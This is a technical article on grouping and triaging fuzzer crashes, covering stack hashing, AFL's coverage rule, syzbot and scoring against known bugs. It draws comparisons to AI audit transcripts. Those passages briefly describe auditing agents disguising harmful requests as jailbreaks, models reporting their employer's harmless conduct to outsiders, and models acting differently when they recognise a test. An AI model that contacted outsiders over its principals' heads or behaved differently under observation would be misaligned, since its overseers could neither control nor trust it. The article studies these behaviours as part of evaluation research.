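# Crash deduplication and triage of large fuzzing result sets, compared with the triage of AI audit transcripts

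## What has to be sorted: crashes, bugs and audit transcripts

Fuzzing tests software by using a program called a fuzzer to run it on very large numbers of generated inputs and save those that make it fail. A single campaign can produce thousands of failing inputs, many of them caused by the same few bugs. Crash triage means working out which failures share a cause, which bugs matter and what a developer should look at first. Developers of language models now face a similar sorting problem, because they use one model to probe another in long simulated conversations, and every probe produces a transcript that somebody may need to read.

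### What a fuzzer saves

Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, trace the word "fuzz" to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that feeds random characters to other software. Most modern fuzzers run a loop, which Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) describe in general form in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*. The fuzzer starts with a few ordinary inputs, picks one, changes it, runs the program on the result and observes what happens. If the run did something new, the fuzzer keeps the changed input and may change it again later. Some fuzzers observe only whether the program crashed, while others also record which branches of the code each run took, so they can keep inputs that reach unexplored code. By default, libFuzzer stops at its first crash, while AFL, another common fuzzer, continues and collects as many different crashes as it can.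 For each crash, the fuzzer saves the input so that a developer can reproduce the failure.

Early fuzzers detected a failure only when the operating system killed the program, but many memory errors don't lead to that. Manès and colleagues give the example of a write past the end of a buffer that replaces a nearby pointer with another valid address. The program may finish normally with a wrong result, and the fuzzer records nothing. Sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler builds into the program, catch many of these errors. They stop the program and print a report when it misuses memory or does something that the programming language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero.

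AddressSanitizer detects memory errors by keeping a map of which addresses the program may use and checking it before each memory access. According to LLVM's manual, *AddressSanitizer*, this typically doubles the running time. The tool exits at the first error it detects, because a program with corrupted memory could produce misleading reports afterwards. Each run therefore reports at most one error, even if the same input would have triggered more.

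Much of triage relies on one part of the report, the stack trace. It lists the functions active at the moment of the crash, innermost first, and each entry is a frame. Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025), in *GPTrace*, print a trace from a small program that draws characters using the FreeType font library. Without memory addresses and arguments, its useful part is short:

```
heap-buffer-overflow, read of 1 byte
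#0  tt_cmap10_char_index       ttcmap.c:1931
#1  FT_Get_Char_Index          ftobjs.c:3347
#2  OutlinePrinter::LoadGlyph  char2svg.cpp:246
#3  OutlinePrinter::Run        char2svg.cpp:217
#4  main                       char2svg.cpp:486
```

The trace shows a chain of calls, with the earliest at the bottom. The program's main function started `Run`, which called `LoadGlyph`, which asked the font library for the index of a character. The library function at the top then read one byte outside the memory it was allowed to access. The numbers on the right are lines of source code. The original trace has eight more frames above these, all from the operating system or the sanitizer's reporting code.

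### Crash site and root cause

The top of a stack trace gives the crash site, where the program failed. The root cause is the mistake whose repair stops the crash, and it can be far from the crash site. Suppose a function `open_record` creates a pointer to a block of memory but frees the block before returning. Three other functions, `print_record`, `save_record` and `compare_record`, use the pointer later. Depending on the input, the program crashes in any of the three, and the three stack traces begin with different frames. None of them contains `open_record`, because that function left the stack when it returned, before the crash. Correcting one line in `open_record` stops all three crashes.

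A sanitizer report helps somewhat with this kind of error. LLVM's manual has a five-line program that allocates an array, frees it and then reads from it. The report on that program contains separate stack traces for the read, the free and the allocation. The trace for the free would lead a developer straight to `open_record`.

Other errors leave less evidence of their cause. Manès and colleagues describe heap corruption that causes a crash only when an unrelated part of the program next requests memory. Fuzzers for firmware, the software built into devices, often have to work without sanitizers, and a single bug can corrupt different variables and so crash the program in many places. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for firmware fuzzers, describes analysts who miss other bugs because they have to work through thousands of crashes from one bug. An earlier team had reported two bugs in the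 firmware of a radio door lock, and a new analysis of crashes from the same fuzzer found another.

Similar traces can also come from different faults. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) shows two crash reports from Eclipse, a programming environment, that developers filed as separate issues even though they have the same exception, the same first frame and then 27 consecutive frames of framework code in common. The trace is still often a good clue. The same paper cites an earlier finding that, among bugs whose fix changed a function on the trace, about 90% of the fixes touched one of the ten innermost frames. That figure leaves out bugs like the one in `open_record`, whose fix touches no function on the trace.

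### When two crashes are one bug

Counting bugs requires a rule for deciding when two crashes come from the same bug. Klees and colleagues call this question subjective, and their rule is that two crashing inputs show the same bug if one minimal fix stops both crashes. The rule works because a fix usually generalises. For example, a length check written for one overlong input stops every overlong input. *FuzzerAid* (2022) labels its crashes in the same way, using the developers' own patches.

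The fix must be minimal because an update that repaired ten mistakes at once would make ten bugs look like one. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for comparing fuzzers, points out that this rule is demanding in practice because it requires a separate fixed version of the program for each bug, and that version must fix only that bug.

To find which change fixed each crash in cxxfilt, a tool that decodes the names in compiled C++ programs, Klees and colleagues built 812 successive versions and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs. One change had imported a batch of repairs together, so the researchers split it by hand into five fixes. They concede that someone else might have split the changes differently.

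Parker, Hicks and colleagues ran a programming contest, described in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019), that used the rule for scoring. Teams wrote programs, other teams submitted test cases that broke them, and the builders then repaired the faults. Failing tests that a single fix corrected counted as "morally the same", and the builders lost points for only one of them. Judges checked, usually in a minute or two, that each fix was "atomic", meaning that it corrected one conceptual flaw. In one round, 375 fixes dealt with 2,252 test cases. Builders never fixed the faults behind about 7,200 other accepted test cases, so the rule could not sort them. Some builders, fearing rejection, also wrote several narrow fixes where the judges would have allowed a general one, which raised the number of fixes.

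The rule handles some cases badly, including one from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for autonomous bug-finding systems run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team's repair system worked on a function that reads the words "true", "false" and "null" from a file. Each word had its own faulty length check, and the organisers counted three vulnerabilities. The system received only a crash from "true" but corrected all three checks in one patch. That patch is minimal if the bug is seen as a single misunderstanding of length checks, but not if it is seen as three wrong lines. Kim and colleagues call such decisions "extremely subjective".

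The reverse also happens, with several fixes for what the public record treats as one fault. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, studied entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities. One entry, CVE-2012-6537, needed the same line added to three functions. Developers added it in three patches, so the rule would count three bugs.

Another entry, CVE-2012-0038, concerned a number that the Linux kernel read from disk. The first patch rejected values above a maximum, but the code stored the number as a signed integer, so a very large value became negative and passed the check. A second patch corrected this 18 days later. Inputs stopped by the first patch and inputs stopped only by the second would count as two bugs, though each patch repaired only half of the fault.

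Such cases are a minority. Qi and colleagues found more than one patch for 1,646 of 25,113 catalogue entries with open-source patches, or about 7%. In 830 of those, developers had patched separate branches or projects, often by porting the same fix, which does little to undermine the rule. In 641, the earlier fix was incomplete. The true share may be higher, since the catalogue contains only patches that someone linked to an entry.

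A patch can also stop a crash without repairing anything. One of PatchIsland's patches wrapped a call to a file-reading library in code that caught the error and returned an empty result. This stops every crash from that error, whatever the cause, so the rule would merge unrelated bugs. Of the system's 14 patches for vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted and that had no suitable tests of normal behaviour, 10 stopped the crash but were wrong. The definition must therefore count only fixes that a competent reader of the code accepts as repairs.

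The rule's main limitation is that no fix exists when triage begins, so researchers count something else until one does. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) counts distinct crash signatures, following the benchmark FuzzBench, and then checks its results on Magma, a set of programs in which each planted bug has an identifier. Grouping crashes is in effect predicting what a later fix will show, and comparing the groups with known bugs shows how often the predictions are wrong.

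### Audit transcripts

An auditing agent is a language model that plays out scenarios with another model, the target, to see how it behaves. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short text describing the scenario to try. The agent makes a plan, writes the target's standing instructions, invents tools and their results, and sends messages as a simulated user. It can also roll the conversation back and try another route. The transcript is the full record of the session, and another language model, the judge, scores it on listed kinds of behaviour, such as deception or attempts to avoid being shut down.

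In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, the agent's seed instruction for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) is to invent a new disguise for a plainly harmful request, such as a role-play or a claim of authority. The judge then gives a score from 1 to 10 for the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation. A clear refusal scores 1, meaningful partial help 5 to 7, and concrete, usable help 8 or more.

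The number of transcripts grows quickly. Anthropic's first demonstration ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more instructions. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), which drew its scenarios from the enlarged set, a single audit could run to 30 agent turns. *AuditBench* (2026) ran 106 scenarios three times on each target, which gave about 318 transcripts per model, and passed only the 50 that a judge scored highest to the AI agents that read them. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

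In an AI audit, a fault is a tendency of the target model, and one tendency can appear in many transcripts. Anthropic placed models as agents in fictional companies, and several tried to report their employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. Some did so even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The companies and documents changed between scenarios, but the behaviour stayed the same. Anthropic removed parts of the scenario in turn and found three that consistently affected the behaviour: how much freedom the target had, whether the leadership was complicit, and how serious the wrongdoing was.

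That comes close to a search for causes, but a counterpart to the minimal fix is hard to find. A developer can retrain a model to remove a behaviour, but retraining may change much else in the model, so it cannot show that two transcripts had one cause in the way a one-line patch can for two crashes. It is also less certain that anything failed. According to LLVM's manual, AddressSanitizer raises no false alarms, whereas another reader might dispute a judge's score. There is further doubt when the target recognises the test, because, as Anthropic notes, its behaviour then no longer shows how it acts in general.

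### The steps of triage

Fuzzing and AI audits both produce many records of few faults, with few people to read them. Herter and colleagues tested their grouping method on more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 50 known bugs, an average of over 6,000 inputs per bug. But in the cxxfilt experiment, one bug accounted for 31,103 inputs and another for two. Someone reading crashes at random would keep seeing the common bug and would almost certainly never see the rare one.

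Manès and colleagues divide triage into removing duplicates, setting priorities and shrinking the inputs. A somewhat longer list covers transcripts as well and makes room for checking the groups and for the people at the end:

| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Saved inputs, or seed instructions with their transcripts | Failures that happen again, each with a fresh report or transcript |
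| Group | Reproduced failures | Groups, each presumed to be one fault |
| Test the groups | Groups, and known faults or fixes to compare them with | An estimate of how often groups split or mix faults, and corrected groups |
| Rank | Corrected groups, with an example of each | A list in order of importance |
| Hand to people | The top of the list, with the evidence | Confirmed faults and repairs, or rejected findings |

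Reproducing a crash means running the saved input again on a build with sanitizers and recording the report. This is also a convenient time to shrink the input, which leaves less to read later. AFL shrinks inputs by setting bytes to zero and shortening the file, and keeps a change only if the program still crashes. Reproduction can fail, because some memory errors crash a program only under certain conditions. A transcript is harder to reproduce, since the same seed instruction produces a different conversation each time. Repeated runs, like the three per scenario in AuditBench, instead show how often a behaviour recurs.

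Grouping can split one bug across several groups (over-counting), which wastes readers' time, or put different bugs into one group (under-counting), where a reader who looks at a single example may never learn of the others. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge weighted each submission by the developer effort it would save or waste. A crashing input earned at most 2 points and a working patch at most 6. Correctly linking all the findings about one vulnerability earned up to 7 points, and a wrong link could lose as many.

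## Grouping crashes by stack hash or coverage

The quickest way to group crashes is to compute a short identifier for each one and put crashes with the same identifier together. Many tools compute it from the stack trace and call the result a stack hash. AFL instead uses the branches that the program took before it crashed. Both methods assume that one bug produces much the same trace or branches every time and that different bugs produce different ones, and neither locates the mistake in the code. Of the 32 fuzzing papers that Klees and colleagues surveyed, seven removed duplicates with stack hashes and seven with AFL's rule.

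### Computing a stack hash

A tool that groups by stack hash repeats the same steps for each crash:

1. Run the saved input on a build with sanitizers and take the stack trace from the report.
2. Drop the frames that can't contain the bug. These come from the sanitizer, the memory allocator, the system libraries and the harness, which is the small wrapper that passes the fuzzer's input to the code under test.
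3. Replace each remaining memory address with a function name, or with a function name and line number.
4. Keep the innermost N frames.
5. Join them into one string and compute its hash, a short number that is always the same for the same string.
6. Look the hash up in a table. If it is there, the crash joins that group. If not, it starts a new one.

For the FreeType crash shown earlier, step 2 removes the frames from the operating system and the sanitizer. With N = 3 and function names only, the string is:

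```
tt_cmap10_char_index | FT_Get_Char_Index | OutlinePrinter::LoadGlyph
```

Crashes with the same three functions at the top of their stack traces go into the same group, even if they fail on different lines.

Step 2 matters more than it seems to. Insinuator's *How Fuzzers Decide if a Crash is Unique* has a small test program that frees the same block of memory twice. The C library notices the second free and stops the program, which leaves this trace:

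```
#0  raise
#1  abort
#2  __libc_message
#3  malloc_printerr
#4  _int_free
#5  main
```

The first five frames are all library code, so a tool that hashed five frames without dropping any would give the same hash to every double free that the library caught in this way, wherever in the program it happened. ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers on many machines, had a similar problem in 2022. It grouped two unrelated bugs in a Rust program together because both caused assertion failures. The first ten or so frames of such a trace belong to Rust's own error handling, and ClusterFuzz compared only the top three.

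Developers therefore maintain lists of functions to ignore. *libcasr 2.13.0*, a crash-analysis library from the Russian research institute ISP RAS, contains patterns adapted from Google code. Its Java patterns remove any frame whose name begins with `java.lang`, `java.net` or several other standard packages. Under a rule in *Signature Generation*, part of the documentation for Mozilla's crash-reporting system Socorro, contributors put a function on the "irrelevant" list if it runs only after the cause of the crash, to handle the crash. Developers have to keep updating these lists because each new language or library adds more such functions.

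Step 3 is necessary because a program may load at a different address each time it runs, so raw addresses can differ between two runs of the same input. The choice between function names and line numbers also changes the groups. A second test program, Insinuator, has one bug, a function `vuln` that writes to a null pointer. `main` calls `vuln` from ten `if` statements, one for each digit. The fuzzer honggfuzz distinguishes these ten calls in its hash, so it reported 10 unique crashes out of 707. Hashing only the function names would have produced one group, because they are always `vuln` and `main`. In the double-free program, the second free always happens at the same place, and honggfuzz reported one unique crash out of 2,454.

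Using names alone has the opposite weakness, because two bugs in one function can get the same hash. Some tools therefore compute a coarse hash from function names and a fine one that also includes line numbers and covers every frame. A reviewer can look through the coarse groups first, then see how the fine hash divides each one. The exploitable plugin for the debugger GDB also prints a two-part hash, but its coarse part evidently uses more than names. On the null-pointer program, the two parts of each hash were identical and each of the ten places got a different hash, so the coarse part merged nothing.

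### How many frames to keep

N is often between 3 and 5, according to Klees and colleagues, but tools differ widely. *FuzzerAid* compared its method with those of honggfuzz and CERT BFF, a fuzzing framework from Carnegie Mellon University. ClusterFuzz calls its signature the "crash state", which its *Glossary* defines as made from the stack trace to remove duplicates. The table also includes afl-collect, a script that gathers crashes from AFL runs, and two systems described below.

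| Tool | Frames in the identifier | Other information in it |
|---|---|---|
| CERT BFF | Top 5 by default | None |
| honggfuzz | Top 7 | Faulting address and last instruction |
| afl-collect | Whole stack | None |
| ClusterFuzz | Top 3 (in 2022) | None in the crash state |
| syzbot | The function that crashed | Kind of error |
| FuzzingBrain-Bench | Up to 3 different function names | Kind of error |

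Klees and colleagues use a short program to show what the choice does. A function `format` corrupts a string and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, and `output` crashes. Two functions, `f` and `g`, both call `format`. Suppose the program also has a second buggy function, `trim`, which corrupts the string in its own way before passing it to `prepare`, and that `h` calls `trim`. The program can then crash with three different traces:

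```
      first bug, via f   first bug, via g   second bug
#0    output             output             output
#1    prepare            prepare            prepare
#2    format             format             trim
#3    f                  g                  h
#4    main               main               main
```

With N = 3, the two crashes from `format` share a hash and the crash from `trim` has its own, which is correct. With N = 5, the hash also covers `f` or `g`, splitting the `format` bug into two groups. With N = 2, the hash covers only `output` and `prepare`, so all three crashes fall into one group.

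N = 3 is the right choice only for this program. If a developer added one more helper function between `prepare` and `output`, the hash would need four frames to reach `format`, and N = 3 would merge the two bugs. A single campaign can reach both shallow and deep bugs, so any fixed N will work badly for some of them. *FuzzerAid*'s tests included a bug in the text browser w3m that CERT BFF split into 89 groups when it hashed five frames and 7 groups when it hashed one.

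Hashing the whole stack doesn't solve the problem either. *FuzzerAid* gives an example in which `bug` frees a pointer and then calls `trigger`, which reads through it. A different mistake elsewhere in the program leaves a pointer without a value, and that pointer also reaches `trigger`. Both mistakes can cause crashes with the same complete trace, from `main` through `foo` and `bug` to `trigger`. The first can also cause a crash through a function called `bar`, which gives a second trace. The whole-stack hash therefore merges the two bugs and splits one of them.

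The kind of error could separate this pair, which is a good reason to include it in the identifier. AddressSanitizer reports a read through a freed pointer as a use after free, but it usually reports a read through an uninitialized pointer as an access to an invalid address.

### syzbot's titles

Google's syzbot fuzzes the Linux kernel continuously and reports what it finds to the kernel's developers. According to *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), syzbot puts crashes under one title if they have the same kind of error and happen in the same function. For example, the title "KASAN: use-after-free Read in map_lookup_elem" covers every crash in which KASAN, the kernel's version of AddressSanitizer, caught `map_lookup_elem` reading freed memory. Unlike a hash, the title is readable and can serve as the subject line of an email. Mu and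 colleagues collected the reports for all bugs that developers had fixed between September 2017 and November 2020, and found 3.24 million crash reports under 2,526 titles.

The rule splits a bug that causes more than one kind of error. Mu and colleagues describe a fault in the kernel function `array_map_alloc`. If a program asks for too many entries, a calculation overflows and the function reserves a buffer of the wrong size. Depending on what happens next, the kernel stops with a page fault or an access outside the buffer, and the two crashes get different titles. According to syzbot's documentation, one bug can sometimes appear in more than 50 ways, so when syzbot searches the kernel's history for the change that introduced a bug, it checks only whether each version crashes, not how.

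The syzbot developers loosened their grouping rule after complaints about duplicates. Vyukov (2021), in *syzbot reporting less duplicates*, announced that all bad memory accesses in one function would now form one group. For example, a use after free and an out-of-bounds read in `skb_segment` had recently produced two reports but would now produce one. Hangs and stalls got their own groups. Vyukov based the new rules on an analysis of all earlier reports and the duplicates among them. However, a bug that crashes in two functions still gets two titles.

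A looser rule also merges more unrelated bugs, but syzbot has a remedy. While a bug is open, syzbot adds every similar crash to the existing report. It closes the bug only once the fix has reached every kernel version it tests, and after that a similar crash opens a new report. So if a group contained two bugs and a developer fixed only one, the other comes back under the same title. Mu and colleagues give the example of "memory leak in hub_event", which covered leaks in several device drivers. A developer fixed one leak, and the reports kept coming. Syzbot still numbers later reports. The title of its *KASAN* (2026), a June report on freed memory in the function `ipvlan_hard_header`, ends in "(4)" because it is the fourth report opened under that name.

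A wrong merge in syzbot therefore usually delays a fix, but a campaign that runs once may lose the bug. How much is lost also depends on which crashes the tool keeps. The *crash deduplication* code in Google's FuzzTest library returns only one arbitrarily chosen crash for each signature, so if two bugs share a signature, a developer sees only one of them.

### AFL's coverage rule

AFL sorts crashes with the same branch record that it uses to choose inputs. The unit is the edge, a jump from one block of code directly to another. AFL saves a crash as "unique" if either of two conditions holds:

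- the run took an edge that no earlier crash had taken, or
- the run missed an edge that every earlier crash had taken.

AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the documentation for the successor to AFL, gives the reasons for this design. Grouping by the faulting address puts unrelated bugs together when the crash happens inside a common library function such as `strcmp`. Hashing the whole stack trace splits one bug into several groups if the program can reach the fault by many routes. Recursion makes this worse, because a function that calls itself can add any number of frames.

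Grouping by coverage can also count one bug several times when the program reaches it by different paths. Klees and colleagues describe a program with a function that always crashes. The program calls it from one branch if the input starts with "a" and from another if it doesn't. Suppose AFL first tries "apple" and saves it as a unique crash. It then tries "pear", which takes the other branch. No earlier crash took that edge, so AFL saves a second unique crash for the same bug. "Plum" takes the same edges as "pear", so AFL discards it. A stack hash made from function names would put all three inputs into one group.

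On Insinuator's null-pointer program, AFL++ and honggfuzz each reported 10 unique crashes. On its double-free program, AFL++ again reported 10, but honggfuzz reported one. In both programs, the ten digits lead through ten different branches, and AFL++ counts these separately even if the crash is identical.

According to the AFL++ documentation, the count is inflated early in a run, but the effect is strongly self-limiting. After the first crash, the set of edges taken by at least one crash equals the set taken by every crash. Each further unique crash must add at least one edge to the first set or remove at least one from the second. If the program has E edges, at most E such changes are possible, so one run can save at most E + 1 unique crashes. For Insinuator's programs, with 23 edges, the limit is 24. A large program can have tens of thousands of edges, which puts the limit far above any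 plausible number of bugs. Klees and colleagues found that AFL's rule over-counted the bugs in cxxfilt far more than stack hashes did.

The rule can also discard a new bug, because AFL compares each crash with all earlier crashes together. Suppose one crash took edges 1 and 2, and another took edges 3 and 4. A crash from a different bug then takes edges 1 and 4. Neither edge is new, and the earlier crashes have no edge in common that this one could lack, so AFL drops the input even though no earlier crash followed the same path. AFL would have saved this crash if it had come first, so the set of unique crashes depends on the order in which the fuzzer finds them.

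### When a hash is the right first pass

Despite these errors, a stack hash is usually a sensible place to start, mainly because each crash needs only one run and one lookup. Comparing every pair among the 300,000 crashes that Herter and colleagues used would take about 45 billion comparisons. The hash also works while the fuzzer is still running, since a new crash can be looked up in the table without the other crashes. When a report arrives, Ubuntu's crash reporter, Apport, computes a signature from the call stack and uses it to check for duplicates.

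A hash of function names is also fairly stable. It doesn't change when a developer adds a line near the top of a file, whereas a hash that includes line numbers may change and put an old bug into a new group. This is a strong reason to prefer function names in a campaign that tests a new version every day for months.

Hashing first leaves fewer crashes for slower methods, such as those that score how similar two traces are. *Casr-Cluster* (2021), a tool for crashes in Linux programs, can remove duplicates in a separate pass before clustering. It is better for the hash to split one bug across several groups than to merge different bugs into one, because a later step can join groups but can't recover a crash that the first pass threw away. Keeping several inputs from each group, instead of one, reduces the damage from a wrong merge and takes little extra storage.

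Some recent work goes no further than the hash. Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, measure how well language models find bugs. A model receives the source code of an open-source project and a harness, and writes inputs that should crash the program in as many different ways as possible. There are 77 such challenges from 43 projects. The identifier of a run r is

```
sig(r) = type(r) | f1(r) | ... | fk(r),   with k between 0 and 3
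```

Here type(r) is the kind of fault, and f1 to fk are the first distinct function names left in the trace after filtering. The filter removes frames from the sanitizer, the allocator, the fuzzing driver, the language runtime, system libraries and the harness. It also strips parameter lists from the names and keeps only one entry for a repeated function, which limits the effect of recursion. If no frames are left, k is 0 and the signature is only the kind of fault, so all such crashes with the same kind of fault count as one.

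The benchmark runs each input three times and counts it only if all three runs crash with the same signature. ClusterFuzz similarly considers a crash reliable only if it produces the same crash state every time. The benchmark's rule excludes some real faults. In one example, several functions called one another in a loop until the program ran out of stack space. Each run stopped at a different point in the loop and produced a different signature, so the benchmark did not count the crash.

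Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the signature favours stability over finding the root cause. A bug that a model reaches through several call paths can count several times. Deciding whether two crashes have the same cause requires a person to study the execution paths and the source code, which they call "impractical for every model-generated finding". They also leave fixed versions of the programs out of the benchmark, so that its results don't depend on whether a developer's patch was correct and complete. This avoids the problems with patches described earlier, but it also prevents checking the signatures against the fixes.

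A cap limits the effect on the scores by counting at most three signatures per model in each challenge. In a challenge based on the PDF library PDFBox, Claude Opus 4.8 produced 4 signatures, Sonnet 4.6 produced 7 and Haiku 4.5 produced 8, so all three received the same credit, although Haiku had the lowest score overall. The counts alone don't show how many distinct bugs produced Haiku's eight signatures.

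## Checking a grouping against known bugs

To measure how often a method splits or merges bugs, researchers need a program whose bugs they already know. An old version of a widely used program is a good candidate because its developers have since fixed most of the bugs, and its version history contains the fixes. Klees and colleagues used cxxfilt this way to check AFL's coverage rule and a stack hash on the same crashes.

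### The cxxfilt experiment

The crashes came from 24-hour runs of AFL and of AFLFast, a variant that chooses which inputs to change in a different way. AFL's coverage rule had already removed duplicates within each run, so it had counted all 57,142 saved inputs as "unique" crashes. Klees and colleagues replayed them on the 812 successive versions. When an input stopped crashing at some version, they attributed it to the bug fixed in that version.

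A change can also stop a crash without fixing the bug. For example, reading past the end of an array crashes a program only if the address is in memory the program can't access, so an unrelated change to the memory layout can make the crash disappear. The researchers therefore compiled every version with AddressSanitizer and a sanitizer for undefined behaviour, and counted any sanitizer report as a crash.

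The researchers found nine bugs this way and labelled them A to I. Another 98 inputs still crashed the latest version. Four more stopped crashing after changes with no apparent connection to the crash, and the researchers labelled these "unknown". They computed the stack hash from the top three frames of AddressSanitizer's trace.

| Bug | Inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes that also occur in another row |
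|---|---|---|---|
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Unfixed | 98 | 28 | 16 |
| Unknown | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without the 98 unfixed inputs, AFL's coverage rule left 57,044 "unique" crashes for nine bugs, which Klees and colleagues report as a 6,339-fold inflation. Stack hashing did much better, leaving 595 groups, or 66 times the number of bugs, but a developer would still have faced hundreds of groups for bug B alone.

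The figure of 595 is slightly too high because it adds the hashes of the nine bugs (591) to those of the four unknown inputs, so a hash that occurs with two bugs is counted twice. The table has 116 entries for shared hashes, and each shared hash accounts for at least two of them, so there are at most 58 such hashes. Counting each one once leaves at most 553 groups, or about 61 per bug.

Shared hashes cause the opposite error by putting different bugs into one group. Klees and colleagues report that about 16% of hashes were not unique to one bug. This matches 96 shared entries among the 595, so it also counts some hashes more than once, and the true share is at most about 10%. The share varies greatly between bugs. Bug H had a single hash for 568 inputs and shared it with no other bug, while bug F shared 14 of its 15 hashes.

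Only two inputs triggered bug G, and both had stack hashes that also occurred with crashes from other bugs. Klees and colleagues conclude that stack hashing would have discarded the bug. That depends on which input the tool keeps from each group, but a developer who saw one example per hash could easily have seen no crash from G. In five cases, a bug's only crash shared its hash with a crash from another bug.

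Different bugs can share a hash when they damage the same data. *FirmReBugger* describes two overflows in a device's firmware, one in the buffer `dataBuffer` and the other in `pinState`. Both overwrite `uart_handler`, and the program crashes in the same place when it next uses that variable.

The experiment also showed that counting crashes is a poor way to compare fuzzers. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more bugs per run, and the difference in bugs was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Every run found bugs B, D and E, and no run found all nine. A run may therefore have hundreds more crashes than another without finding any more bugs, although even one extra crash may come from an additional bug.

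Klees and colleagues left open whether other programs behave like cxxfilt. Herter and colleagues later tested Crashwalk, a tool that hashes whole stack traces, on crashes from 14 programs. On average, it created about 25 extra groups per bug, and most of them came from a few bugs. It seldom put different bugs in the same group, as one would expect from a hash of the whole trace instead of three frames.

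### Scoring a grouping

Counting groups isn't enough to judge a method, because a method could produce exactly nine groups for nine bugs and still fill each one with a mixture. Researchers therefore compare the groups with the known bugs, input by input. Two common scores, with N as the total number of inputs, are:

```
purity         = (1/N) × sum over groups of the inputs from
                 the group's most frequent bug
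inverse purity = (1/N) × sum over bugs of the inputs in
                 the group that holds most of that bug
```

Purity falls when a group mixes bugs, and inverse purity falls when a bug is spread over several groups. Suppose a fuzzer saves eight crashes from bug X and two from bug Y, and a tool sorts them like this:

```
group 1:  X X X X X
group 2:  X X X Y
group 3:  Y
```

The most common bug in each of the three groups accounts for 5, 3 and 1 inputs, so purity is 9/10 = 0.90. The largest part of X is the 5 inputs in group 1. Y is split evenly, so its largest part is 1 input, and inverse purity is 6/10 = 0.60.

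The F-measure combines both kinds of error. Each pair of a bug and a group has a precision P, the share of the group that comes from the bug, and a recall R, the share of the bug's inputs that are in the group. The pair's score is 2PR/(P + R). The best match for X is group 1, where P is 1 and R is 5/8, which gives 0.77. The best match for Y is group 3, where P is 1 and R is 1/2, which gives 0.67. Weighting these scores by each bug's share of the inputs gives 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.75. F-measure can also mean the harmonic mean of purity and inverse purity, which would be 0.72 here, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

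Giving each crash its own group yields perfect purity, and putting all crashes into one group yields perfect inverse purity. Even the F-measure, which combines the two, can be higher for a useless grouping. In tests by Herter and colleagues on the XML tool xmllint, which had eight bugs, one configuration put every crash into a single group and scored 74%. Another produced 22 groups, which the researchers considered usable, and scored 68%.

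The single group scored well because one bug caused 79% of the crashes. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-Off* (Tiffeau-Mayer, 2026) shows that purity cannot fall below the share of the largest class, and rescales the score so that this minimum becomes 0 and a perfect result stays at 1. After rescaling, the single group on xmllint has a purity of 0 and the 22 groups have roughly 0.2. Inverse purity also has a minimum, the number of bugs divided by the number of inputs. In the example with X and Y, rescaling changes both 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.50.

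Tiffeau-Mayer also recommends reporting the two scores separately, because combining them into one number means fixing in advance the relative weight of the two errors. A team can then discard any grouping that scores worse than another on both, and choose among the rest according to which error is worse for its work.

Neither remedy deals with the worst error, which is losing a rare bug, because all these scores weight bugs by their number of inputs. Suppose a method sorts cxxfilt's nine bugs perfectly, except that it puts G's two inputs into B's group of 31,103. Purity drops by 2 in 57,039, or about 0.004%, and rescaling only doubles the drop. Yet a developer who reads one crash from each group will almost certainly miss G.

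Suppose the method instead keeps G separate but moves 1% of B's inputs into a second group. The only harm is one extra group to look at, but inverse purity drops by about 0.5 percentage points, roughly 155 times as much as purity dropped when G disappeared.

Inverse purity can also miss a lot of wasted work, because for each bug it counts only the inputs in the group that holds the most of them. If half of B's inputs are in one group, the score is the same whether the other half is in one more group or split among 361.

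Counting per bug avoids both problems. Herter and colleagues give each bug two scores. The over-counting score is the number of groups that contain the bug, minus one. The under-counting score is the number of other bugs that share a group with it. In the example, X and Y each score 1 on both. For cxxfilt, stack hashing gives B an over-counting score of 361, and G's under-counting score shows that it shares hashes with other bugs, even though G has only two inputs.

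Under-counting alone doesn't show whether a bug shares one group with another bug or has no group of its own. A table like the one for cxxfilt does, and it is the first thing to check before deciding to read only one crash per group.

### What each error costs

Splitting a bug wastes the time of the people who investigate each part. Mu and colleagues measured how often bugs were split in the Linux kernel, using the 2,526 syzbot titles described earlier. They grouped titles that developers had closed with the same patch, which left 1,686 bugs, so a third of the titles were surplus. Of all the titles, 1,191 (47.1%) shared a bug with at least one other. About 60% of the duplicated bugs had only two titles, but one had 45.

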